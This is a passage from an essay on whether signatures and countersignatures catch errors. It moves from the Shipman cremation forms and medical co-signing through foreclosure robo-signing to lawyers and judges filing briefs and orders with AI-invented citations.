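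The inquiry concluded that requiring a conversation with someone other than the treating doctor would probably have deterred Shipman from some of the killings or exposed him sooner. It had found that he could control himself when he thought he might be discovered. It did not claim that the first awkward answer would have stopped him. He might have told the second doctor that the coroner had approved the cause of death, and some relatives believed his explanations completely. Even the practice nurse would have described Joan Harding's death in his surgery as natural, because he had deceived her too.

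This is a judgement about how one man would have behaved, so nobody can test it. But it could be right even if each conversation revealed little. If each had an independent 3% chance of starting an effective investigation, a hundred conversations would have about a 95% chance of starting at least one. The 3% is invented, but the calculation shows why even a modest source of independent information can be a serious threat to someone who has to face it repeatedly.

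### How the inquiry judged the signers

The inquiry judged the conduct of ten second doctors against the standard of a reasonably competent and conscientious GP. It criticised six of them for signing forms that did not make medical sense and for missing patterns across several deaths. It did not criticise them for failing to question relatives, since most of the profession also failed to do so. The table covers seven of the ten and Linda Reynolds, who died before she could give evidence.

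| Second doctor | Forms signed for Shipman | Patients he had killed | The inquiry's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Booth | 41 | 29 | Missed clusters of deaths with Shipman present, and wrongly signed two forms |
| Jeremy Dirckze | 44 | 25 | Missed a pattern of patients dying alone soon after a visit, and wrongly signed one form |
| Stephen Farrar | 23 | 9 | Missed unusual features in several deaths, and should have refused to sign at least one form |
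| Alastair MacGillivray | 44 | 25 | Missed a pattern of patients dying alone, and should have refused to sign two forms |
| Rajesh Patel | 29 | 22 | Criticised over one form |
| Stephen Proctor | 17 | 6 | No individual criticism |
| Vikram Tanna | 9 | 8 | No individual criticism |
| Linda Reynolds | 11 | 11 | No criticism, and led the report to the coroner |

Shipman had killed 135 of the 218 patients in the table, or 62%. One form Dirckze signed gave the cause of death as "natural causes", which does not identify a cause. MacGillivray signed for a woman who had supposedly died alone of pneumonia about an hour after Shipman left her without care. The inquiry doubted that refusing such forms would have exposed Shipman, because he could have claimed to have since spoken to the coroner, and his colleagues would not have checked.

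The Brooke Practice doctors shared the forms out, so each saw only about a fifth of them. They also noticed different oddities. The forms Booth saw often placed Shipman at the death, while those MacGillivray saw described patients who had died alone.

Reynolds joined the practice in 1996 and noticed that she was signing far more forms than she had at her previous practice. No single form gave her enough reason to refuse, and her partners reassured her by explaining that Shipman had many elderly patients. In February 1998 Deborah Bambroffe, a funeral director, told Booth that she was worried about how many of Shipman's patients were dying, many of them elderly women found dressed and sitting in a chair. Reynolds reported the practice's concerns to the coroner on 24 March. The police investigated but did not detect the murders, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest that September.

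None of the ten doctors told the inquiry that they now spoke to a relative before signing. They seemed willing to do so only if it became compulsory.

### What replaced the forms

The Shipman Inquiry made 48 recommendations, including a new coroner service, a system of death certification with two forms, and a legal duty on certain people to report concerns about a death. New Law Journal's *SHIPMAN MEASURES* (2007) reported a government proposal to let bereaved families inspect the medical forms before a cremation, and new regulations gave them that right from 2009. The second doctor's certificate remained in use under a new name until 2020, when the government suspended it during the Covid pandemic. It was abolished in 2022.

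Since September 2024, a medical examiner has had to review every death in England and Wales that a coroner does not investigate, whether the family chooses burial or cremation. The examiner is a senior doctor who did not treat the patient. The treating doctor doesn't choose the examiner, and the family pays no fee. The examiner reviews the medical records and gives the family a chance to ask questions and raise concerns. Examiners therefore have independent information that most second doctors lacked, but this doesn't show how many errors or crimes they find.

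### Residents' notes and the attending's signature

In American teaching hospitals, residents, who are doctors training in a specialty, write many of the patient notes, and the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, signs them. Attendings often have better information than the English second doctors had, because they may have examined the patient themselves. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, generally pays for an attending's part in care that a resident provides only if the notes show that the attending took part, and a countersignature alone is not enough.

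An attending who wants to check the note itself has a lot to read. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* analysed 60,127 notes and found that the median resident's note was 10,690 characters long, more than five times the length of the median attending's note. Residents had copied half of the text in their notes from elsewhere and typed only 16%, and the rest came from templates. The median length of residents' progress notes grew by 21% between 2017 and 2022.

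A note of 10,690 characters is about 1,800 words and takes seven to eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace. An attending with ten such notes to sign would need more than an hour just to read them. Much of the text would be familiar from the day before, so the attending would be tempted to skim and could easily miss a new error.

Few studies have directly measured how often attendings correct these notes. The closest evidence concerns doctors who sign notes they dictated themselves. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* counted the errors in the software's draft, in the version edited by a professional transcriptionist, and in the version the doctor signed.

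| Type of note | Errors in the software's draft | Errors after the transcriptionist | Errors after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 discharge summaries | 3,892 | 195 | 163 |
| 83 office notes | 2,513 | 128 | 53 |

The transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors in both types of note. When doctors signed the notes, the remaining errors fell by 59% in office notes but by only 16% in discharge summaries. In the discharge summaries, medication errors fell from 14 to 6, but all nine errors about diagnoses and all 14 about physical examinations remained. So some doctors corrected their notes before signing, but many errors remained. Comparing the doctors with the transcriptionists is slightly unfair, because the doctors started with errors the transcriptionists had already missed. Doctors would also find it harder to check a resident's note than one they remembered dictating.

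In a small English study, *Comparing physician associates and foundation year two doctors-in-training undertaking emergency medicine consultations*, reviewers re-read 40 emergency department records. They found three with errors that would have altered the patient's treatment, and could confirm that a senior doctor had reviewed the case in only one of the three. Three records are too few to estimate how often senior review fails.

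### Signing an order after the patient has had the drug

In an emergency, a doctor may call out an order and sign it afterwards. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* found that 23 of 163 spoken drug orders in trauma care (14.1%) were complete. Most left out the route for giving the drug, which is often obvious in that setting, but 38% gave no dose and 26.4% did not name the drug.

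*Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* linked 37 of 58 errors in giving drugs in an intensive care unit to spoken orders. Judging whether spoken orders are riskier than written ones would also require knowing how many of each the staff received.

If the nurse has already given the wrong dose, the doctor's signature can correct the record or stop the next dose, but it can't prevent the first. Having the nurse repeat the order aloud before acting on it is a more useful check. At an Iranian hospital described in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry*, nurses verified and countersigned doctors' electronic orders, looking for typing mistakes, wrong menu choices and obvious dosing errors. They could query an order before carrying it out.

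Until 2012, Medicare required doctors to sign spoken orders within 48 hours if state law set no deadline. There is little good evidence on whether the deadline helped catch errors, or whether errors rose after Medicare dropped it.

### Dropping the countersignature on physician assistants' charts

Physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, traditionally under a doctor's supervision. Many American states and hospitals have required a doctor to co-sign some of their charts, but some of these signatures exist for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Let's celebrate a big improvement*, Salem Health, a hospital system, told its staff that doctors had been co-signing all orders and notes because of how its records software was configured. After analysts changed the settings, doctors had to co-sign only three kinds of document for physician assistants: the admission order, the admission history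 and examination, and the discharge summary.

The physician assistants' professional association (AAPA, 2017) argued that rigid co-signature rules take doctors away from patients. It preferred to let teams decide. A team might, for instance, have a doctor review the note on a complex case. The association has an obvious interest in fewer controls on its members, but a doctor who reads a few difficult charts may well find more problems than one who signs hundreds.

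Several states have since relaxed their rules. According to Credentialing Resource Center's *Physician assistants move from supervision to collaboration*, California dropped requirements in 2019 for doctors to review and countersign portions of patients' records. Hawaii had required doctors to review every chart, but from July 2019 it required review of half the charts of assistants with less than six months' experience and none for those with more than a year. Hawaii kept some review for the newest assistants, who were presumably the most likely to make errors.

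A New Hampshire legislative committee (2024) studied states that had relaxed or abolished collaboration agreements between physician assistants and doctors. It found no decline in safety or quality and cited a study showing no rise in malpractice cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Removing PA supervision does not affect patient care, report finds*. This evidence is reassuring but weak, because the agreements cover much more than signatures and the committee was not neutral. Its remit also included making New Hampshire attractive to physician assistants.

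Malpractice figures are also a crude measure of safety. *Medical Malpractice Payment Reports of Physician Assistants/Associates Related to State Practice Laws* cites earlier research in which physician assistants had lower rates of malpractice, and smaller payments, than physicians. But the assistants may treat less risky patients, and an injured patient may prefer to sue the supervising doctor. Most charting errors never reach a court, so a modest loss of safety might not show up in the figures.

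### Reading the scan again

A real second check requires the second person to examine the evidence themselves. In radiology, a second reader can look at the same images and reach their own conclusion without relying on a colleague's description. In British breast screening, two readers normally examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and another reader or a panel settles disagreements. At many American teaching hospitals, a resident interprets urgent scans overnight and an attending reads the same images the next morning. If the attending disagrees, the hospital can record the change and tell the doctors treating the patient.

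Suppose two doctors read the same images and each misses 20% of the visible cancers. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 4%. In practice, doctors tend to miss the same faint or unusual cancers, so together they will probably miss between 4% and 20%. If the second doctor signs the report without opening the images, the two will still miss 20%.

A second reader who has seen a colleague's opinion may be drawn towards it, so a reading made without that opinion is a stronger check. But disagreement alone does not show who is right. An attending can wrongly overrule a resident, and a second reading can produce false alarms as well as find missed cancers. To find out who was right, the hospital has to compare both readings with later evidence, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

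## Signatures on court papers, from foreclosure affidavits to invented citations

Judges cannot investigate every fact or look up every precedent in the papers they receive, so they rely on witnesses who swear to facts in affidavits and lawyers who sign the legal arguments. Unlike the doctors who countersigned Harold Shipman's forms, people who sign court papers usually face an opponent who gains by exposing a false statement. Even so, employees of American mortgage companies swore to thousands of foreclosure affidavits a month without reading them, until the practice came to light in 2010. Since 2023, lawyers have repeatedly signed briefs citing cases that AI systems invented.

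### What Jeffrey Stephan swore to

When a homeowner stops paying a mortgage, the lender can foreclose, taking the house and selling it. In 23 states lenders usually do this through the courts. If the homeowner contests the case, the lender can ask the judge to decide it without a trial, supporting the request with an affidavit that sets out the debt.

Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, which handled payments and foreclosures on home loans. Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, used one of them against Nicole Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine. Stephan had sworn that he had custody and control of the loan records, and that a true copy of her loan agreement was attached. In June 2010 her lawyer, Thomas Cox, questioned him under oath. In Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he described the usual steps:

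1. An outside lawyer drafted the affidavit, filled in the amounts owed and uploaded it to a shared computer system.
2. Stephan's staff printed it and stamped his name on it. They did not verify the information.
3. Stephan compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow balance with the company's computer records. He also looked at the borrower's name, the due date if there was one, and whether he had authority to sign for the lender.
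4. He signed the affidavit and returned it to his staff, who took it to a notary. He did not appear before the notary himself.
5. The staff sent the affidavit back to the lawyer.

Stephan did not read every paragraph, inspect the exhibits or check that they were attached. He agreed that he did not know whether anything apart from the balances and the due date in an affidavit was true. He could access the records by computer but did not control them, and he did not know how the company kept them accurate. If someone had credited a borrower's payment to the wrong account, Stephan's comparison would not have revealed it.

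He said he relied on the outside lawyers to make sure the documents were correct. The lawyers then used his oath to prove figures they had supplied themselves. As with the walkway connection at the Hyatt Regency, each side could assume the other had done the checking.

### How much time each document got

Stephan estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and accepted that he might have signed 10,000 a month a few months earlier. Even if he did nothing but sign for 22 eight-hour days a month, he would have had 106 seconds per document at 6,000 a month and 63 at 10,000. He also said he signed about 400 a day, which allows 72 seconds each.

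Yet he testified that he checked the figures in every affidavit and spent five to ten minutes on each. At that pace, 400 affidavits would take 33 to 67 hours. Some of the 400 were deeds and other documents that needed less attention, but even at five minutes each, he could have finished only 96 affidavits in an eight-hour day, with no time for the other 304 documents.

ProPublica collected depositions showing similar practices at several other companies. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and relied on a contractor to check the information. Herman John Kennerty of Wells Fargo checked only the dates. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase did not know the facts herself, but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

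A larger penalty for Stephan would not have given him more time to check documents. To spend five minutes on each of 400 documents a day, GMAC would have needed more than four full-time signers. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, each five-minute check would have cost $2.50, a trivial sum next to the value of a house. Stephan's pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company procedure. GMAC decided how many documents he received, so only a threat to GMAC, or Stephan's refusal to sign, could have produced the time needed to check them.

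### Who paid for the false affidavits

A Florida court had already penalised GMAC in 2006 over a similar affidavit, but the practice continued. In September 2010 the judge in Bradbury's case found that Stephan's affidavit had been submitted in bad faith and ordered the lender's side to pay some of her legal costs.

The wider scandal was far more expensive. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states on 20 September 2010, and companies owned by JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and PNC soon halted foreclosure sales too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. In 2012 the five largest banks in the field settled with state and federal authorities. *Robo Signers* (Liddell and Liddell, 2013) reported estimates of the settlement's value ranging from $26 billion to $39 billion, though much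 of this was relief for borrowers rather than cash. The settlement did not cover criminal liability.

Few signers faced a comparable personal penalty. Ohio's attorney general sued Stephan along with GMAC and its parent company, but no prosecutor appears to have charged him with a crime. Nevada charged two employees of Lender Processing Services, a large foreclosure contractor, with 606 counts between them, but a judge dismissed the case in 2013. Lorraine Brown, the founder of the document company DocX, received a five-year federal prison sentence the same year. Her staff had signed other people's names, which is much easier to prove than that someone didn't read a document. An employee who signed in their own name without reading could reasonably have expected the employer to bear most of the consequences if anyone found out.

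### Whether the underlying files were wrong

The banks maintained that the problem was only procedural and that they had not evicted anyone who deserved to stay. In November 2010 the Congressional Research Service said nobody yet knew whether that was true. Two federal reviews later gave partial answers.

Bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in April 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. They also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy or was legally protected as a member of the armed forces. The regulators then ordered the banks to hire consultants for a much larger review. They ended the review early for most of the banks, in January 2013, and replaced it with fixed payments to borrowers. Their figures for the completed files implied that roughly 4%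 to 6.5% contained an error that called for compensation.

Many of the files behind that range came from borrowers who had complained or belonged to groups that regulators considered high-risk, and the errors included excessive fees and mishandled requests for easier loan terms. The range is therefore not an error rate for affidavits. Some affidavits in those files may have been accurate even though the bank had treated the borrower wrongly.

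An audit for the City of San Francisco found apparent violations of the law in 84% of foreclosures conducted between January 2009 and November 2011, according to Liddell and Liddell. The auditors counted legal defects in the paperwork, most of which have no bearing on whether the borrower owed the money, and this helps explain the gap between 84% and the federal figures. California lenders also usually foreclose without going to court, so the audit mostly covered documents other than court papers.

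A signer who assumed that nearly all the borrowers were behind on their payments was probably right. But at 8,000 documents a month, even a 1% error rate would mean 80 wrong documents, and a borrower wrongly facing eviction could lose their home.

In October 2010, New York's courts responded by requiring another signature, from the lender's lawyer, affirming that the foreclosure papers were accurate. Liddell and Liddell cite a news report from that December that filings had plunged. Lawyers may have refused to sign what they could not confirm, but several large mortgage companies had suspended foreclosures in the same weeks, so the new requirement cannot explain the whole fall. Counting how many delayed cases lawyers later filed with corrected figures would help separate the two causes.

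### What a lawyer certifies under Rule 11

In the American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure defines what a lawyer's signature on a complaint, motion or brief means. The original 1938 rule, which courts rarely enforced, required the lawyer to believe there was good ground for the paper and allowed discipline only for wilful violations.

In 1983 the Supreme Court adopted a much stricter version. A lawyer's signature now certified that they had read the paper and, after "reasonable inquiry", believed it was well grounded in fact and supported by existing law or a good-faith argument for changing the law. Honest belief no longer excused a lawyer who had not looked into the matter, so the standard changed from something close to knowledge to negligence. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances. A lawyer who takes a case the day before the legal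 deadline can rely more heavily on the client's account than one who has six months to investigate.

The court had to impose a sanction if it found a violation, and usually made the lawyer pay some of the opponent's legal fees. In 1989 the Supreme Court decided that the penalty fell on the lawyer who signed, not on the firm, because the duty was personal and the signer could not delegate it. Under this rule, a judge would have penalised the lawyer who signed for a firm like GMAC's outside counsel, however heavy the caseload the firm had assigned.

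A new version took effect in December 1993. It kept the duty to investigate but changed the penalties.

| | 1983 version | 1993 version |
|---|---|---|
| Must the court punish a violation? | Yes | No, the judge can choose |
| Can the lawyer withdraw the paper and avoid a penalty? | No | Yes, within 21 days after the opponent serves a motion for sanctions |
| What is the penalty for? | In practice, often to repay the opponent's legal fees | To deter repetition, usually with any fine going to the court |
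| Is the lawyer's firm responsible? | No, after the 1989 decision | Ordinarily yes |
| Does the duty continue after signing? | No, courts looked at the time of signing | Yes, if the lawyer goes on arguing the point |

Supporters of the 21-day period argued that the old rule had discouraged lawyers from dropping a bad claim, because dropping it looked like an admission that they should never have filed it. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that lawyers could now file careless papers, wait to see whether anyone complained, and withdraw them without punishment. Both arguments are sound. The change encourages lawyers to correct errors after an opponent finds them, but gives them less reason to check beforehand. New York's city auditors similarly let architects fix defective plans without a penalty.

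The 21-day period for withdrawing a paper does not apply when the judge raises the problem without a motion. But *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that in New York's federal courts, a judge who does so must find bad faith. In practice, the rule is therefore much more lenient on carelessness than the words "reasonable inquiry" suggest, because a merely careless lawyer may escape punishment by withdrawing the paper if the opponent catches the error, or by pleading honest carelessness if the judge does.

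### Whether lawyers investigated more

Marshall, Kritzer and Zemans surveyed more than 3,000 lawyers in three federal circuits about their work under the 1983 version of Rule 11 (*The Use and Impact of Rule 11*, 1992). A majority said the rule had led them to review papers more carefully before filing, the most common change reported. Smaller groups said they had turned down a case or talked a client out of suing because of the rule.

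The survey is some of the most direct evidence that a penalty attached to a signature makes signers check the work. Its findings fit the rule, which required a reasonable inquiry, and the sanctions courts were imposing at the time. But lawyers have an obvious reason to describe themselves as careful, and the survey did not measure what they did before 1983. "Extra review" could mean interviewing a witness or only rereading the draft. The researchers also could not tell how many unfounded claims the extra review stopped.

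The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed 751 federal judges in 1990. About four in five thought the 1983 rule had had a positive effect on litigation, and about the same share wanted to keep it. In 2005 the centre surveyed 278 district judges, and 87% preferred the 1993 version to both the 1983 rule and a bill that would have restored mandatory sanctions. Many of the judges in the second survey may have had little experience of the 1983 rule. But large majorities favoured each version while it was in force, which suggests that judges' approval is a poor guide to which version made lawyers more careful.

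Judges can see which claims turn out to be baseless, but not how many hours a lawyer spent on them before filing. A better test would have compared the share of claims that failed for lack of evidence before and after each change. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the mix of cases changes over time and a claim can fail after a reasonable investigation.

The harms were easier to see. Lawyers used Rule 11 motions as a tactic against each other, so courts spent time deciding whether a paper had been reasonable as well as whether it was right. The committee that drafted the 1993 version concluded that the old rule had affected plaintiffs more often than defendants and had sometimes created conflicts between lawyers and their own clients. Some of the lawyers surveyed by Marshall and colleagues had dropped claims or defences they believed had merit. Civil rights lawyers were especially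 worried, since they often have to sue before they can obtain documents from the other side. A strict penalty can therefore lead signers to avoid uncertain work, some of which may be valuable.

### The brief in Mata v. Avianca

Most errors under Rule 11 involve judgement about how strong the evidence was or how far a precedent reaches. Whether a cited case exists is a question of fact, however, and the signer, the opponent or the judge can answer it in minutes by looking the case up.

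In 2023 the lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, filed a brief that relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had done the research but was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had not read any of the cases. When the judge ordered the lawyers to produce them, they submitted more text generated by ChatGPT.

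Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). They and their firm had to pay $5,000. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, Castel based his finding of bad faith on "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. So both the lawyers' failure to check the cases and their conduct after the opponent questioned those cases counted against them.

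The software writer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. By 2025, when he wrote *AI Hallucination Cases*, he considered that hope naive.

### Larger penalties and repeat offenders

Two years after *Mata*, Judge Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, concluded in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. Three lawyers from a large firm were defending a former head of the state's prisons. One had added ChatGPT's citations to two motions without checking them, and the other two had let the motions be filed under their names without checking the additions. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to their clients, their opponents and the judges in their other pending cases.

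This penalty affects a lawyer's reputation much more directly than a fine that a firm can pay. It also applied to lawyers who had not used AI themselves, which gives senior lawyers a reason to ask how a colleague produced a draft. Currier (2026) reproduces an *ABA Journal* report that more judges are faulting co-counsel in this position. Manasco did not punish the firm, which had warned its staff about AI and investigated quickly.

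Some lawyers still did not check their citations after a judge had caught them. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had not checked the citations himself. After the judge ordered him to explain, he included a false citation in his response and another in a later brief. In February 2026 the judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

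Looking up those 60 cases would have taken two hours, at two minutes each. By the later briefs, the lawyer knew that his method produced errors and that the judge was looking for them, so neither ignorance nor a small chance of getting caught can explain why he didn't look them up. Masnick (2026) reports that in another case, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation filed a corrected brief that contained more invented cases.

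Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a series of rulings about a New York lawyer who let other people use his login for the court's filing system. They filed papers with his typed signature that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. Like the stamp of an engineer who lends it out, the signature no longer showed that a qualified person had taken part in the work. One of the papers still contained an AI tool's remark that it had produced "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court fined the lawyer and his client and referred him for discipline.

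The typical penalty is much smaller than in these cases. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the main public database of such decisions. Only 116, or about 20%, recorded a professional sanction. A payment of more than one dollar was recorded in 158 entries, some of which also recorded a professional sanction. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38.

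Suppose that AI invents a citation in one brief in five, that a lawyer can always find it by spending $600 worth of time checking the brief, and that the only loss from missing it is a $3,000 payment. Even if the court catches every such brief, checking saves an average of $600 per brief, which only equals its cost. The usual payment alone would therefore not persuade a lawyer to check if he or she believed that errors were rarer than one in five. The error rate and the $600 are hypothetical, and harm to a client or a career makes the real loss larger.

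Several courts have also tied the penalty to what the lawyer did after the error came to light. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court said it would probably have fined the lawyer less than $2,500 if she had been more forthcoming. Such leniency protects the court by encouraging lawyers to admit and correct errors quickly, but it gives them less reason to look for errors before filing.

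### What a count of caught cases can show

The usual measure of the problem is a database of court decisions that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started in the spring of 2025. It covers decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries concern false citations, and many record only a warning. About 60% of the American entries involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose and may have no access to a legal research service.

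The database grew from 129 cases in May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, 2025) to 712 that December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The number of decisions does not prove that liability has failed, because it depends on how many lawyers use AI, how often the AI invents something, how many lawyers check, and how often courts notice what they miss. AI use has clearly risen. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates had used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opponents now know what to look for and can look up citations with free tools. Charlotin also sells an automated checker.

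By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. The count would rise that much without any change in how carefully lawyers checked if, for example, five times as many briefs contained AI research and courts became three times as likely to notice a false citation. Those multipliers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones. The rise therefore shows that the threat of sanctions did not stop lawyers from filing invented citations, but the threat may still have had some effect.

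More recently, however, the number of recorded cases has fallen. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, also reported falls in the second and third quarters. A few months earlier, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) had described the American problem as accelerating, because the United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

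Delays in adding cases may explain part of the fall. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held only 712 in the last days of 2025. If the quarterly figures use the date of the decision, Charlotin must have added roughly 230 older decisions later, about a quarter of the 944. The counts for recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way, and the small drop between the first and second quarters could disappear.

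Even a real fall in false citations would not show that penalties had made lawyers more careful. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes a test of 20 models, reported in *Nature*, in which the new models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. The analysis had not been peer reviewed and covered academic references, not court decisions. But if the models' legal citations have improved in the same way, fewer false ones would reach the courts even if lawyers checked less.

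The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Of the 3,609 errors in the analysis that Legal Reader describes, 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real one to see whether it supports the argument. If AI tools stop inventing cases but still misrepresent real ones, a lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will miss most of the errors.

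Science has a better kind of count, one that doesn't depend on anyone complaining about a paper. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. A similar audit of randomly chosen court filings would show what share of briefs contain a false citation. If it separated lawyers from people representing themselves and recorded which courts had recently punished someone, it could also show whether errors fell where the penalty was most visible. It would still miss errors that lawyers had corrected before filing.

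Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered". He may be right, given how many papers courts receive, but his database is not enough to tell, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed or how many false citations went unnoticed.

### Courts that ask for an extra certificate

Some courts have responded by requiring lawyers to sign another statement. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's language against reliable sources. Other judges adopted their own versions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

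The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered requiring a certificate from every lawyer and decided against it. There is a good case for that decision, since Rule 11 already makes lawyers responsible for their citations, whatever tool they used. A rule limited to generative AI would also have to distinguish it from ordinary software, which can be difficult. Legal research services increasingly include AI features, and a lawyer may not know which parts of a result came from one. In a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library, leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

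The best argument for a certificate is that it can turn carelessness into a knowingly false statement. A lawyer who signs an ordinary brief without reading the cases can say they honestly believed the cases were real, but a lawyer who also signs "I have looked up every case cited here" knows whether that is true. This matters most in courts where a judge must find bad faith to sanction a lawyer without a motion. A general promise that the filing is accurate would add much less, because a careless lawyer could still claim to have believed it.

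The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, used certificates more narrowly. In June 2026, according to Vaquill, it required them for two years from a firm whose lawyers it had sanctioned over false citations. This puts the extra work on people who have shown they need it. But a certificate is easy to paste into a document, and it would not have helped with the lawyer who let others file papers under his login.

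Requiring lawyers to link each citation to the text of the case might do more. Austin (2026) discussed this idea in March. Someone has to find the case to create a working link, and the judge can open the link in a second. The lawyer could still link to a real case without reading it, so links would do little to prevent misrepresented holdings.

Nobody has yet shown whether certificates reduce false citations. Federal judges began requiring them at different times, which makes a comparison possible, but judges who had already seen false citations may have been more likely to require one. Researchers would need to sample filings from before and after each judge's order and compare them with filings submitted to judges in the same court who did not require certificates.

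### Judges who signed invented citations

Judges have also signed orders that contained invented cases. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Each later told a Senate committee chairman that a member of his staff had used AI on a draft, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. The judges' signatures did not ensure that anyone had completed that review.

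False citations can also end up in a judge's order. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, then sign it. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the appeals court threw out an order that relied on nonexistent cases and that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted. It fined the lawyer $2,500. In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court vacated another trial court order, in *Payne v. State*, over invented and misrepresented cases. Charlotin's entry lists both the prosecutor and the judge as responsible for the error, and records a six-month suspension from appearing before that court and 12 hours of legal training.

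The problem also occurs outside the United States. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. India's Supreme Court is examining a claim that a company law tribunal in Mumbai cited several Supreme Court judgments that nobody can find.

Judges are immune from damages for their decisions, so a judge who signs a flawed order does not usually face a fine or a lawsuit, and the signature is not a certification signature in the full sense. An appeal can correct the order, but the judge suffers little beyond embarrassment. There are far too few of these cases to compare judges' error rates with those of lawyers. But a judge who signs a proposed order has a strong reason to think someone has already looked up the cases, because the lawyer who drafted it had a duty to do so and the opponent had a chance to object. The order in *Shahid*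 contained invented cases even though both the lawyer and the judge had handled it.

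## Experiments on accountability and signing

Court records and audits show what happened after someone signed, but seldom what the same person would have done without signing. Certification rules tend to be introduced with other reforms, and signers often choose which jobs to take. An experimenter can avoid both problems by giving two groups the same work, containing the same errors, telling only one group that it will have to answer for the result, and counting the errors each group misses. But an experimenter can't threaten volunteers with the loss of a licence, so most of these experiments use an interview or a small bonus in place of the legal penalty.

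### When answering for a decision improves it

In psychology, "accountability" means a person's expectation that they may have to justify their views or actions to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that it could reduce bias, increase it or have no effect. People thought most carefully and self-critically when they learned they would be accountable before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience believed. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how they reached the decision than about the decision itself.

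In 1983, Tetlock tested whether it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a verdict. Participants read written evidence from a murder case. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever evidence came first. Those told before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this error, but those told only afterward made it too, by which time they could no longer go back and read the evidence more carefully.

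People can satisfy an audience more easily when they know what it wants. Tetlock's *Accountability* assumes that people generally want the approval of those they answer to, which they can win by agreeing with them. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated meeting to stress the information their colleagues and clients would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information.

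Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that people at work usually know their audience. A controller asked to sub-certify a division's figures knows head office hopes for a clean signature. The doctors who countersigned Shipman's forms knew he expected them to agree.

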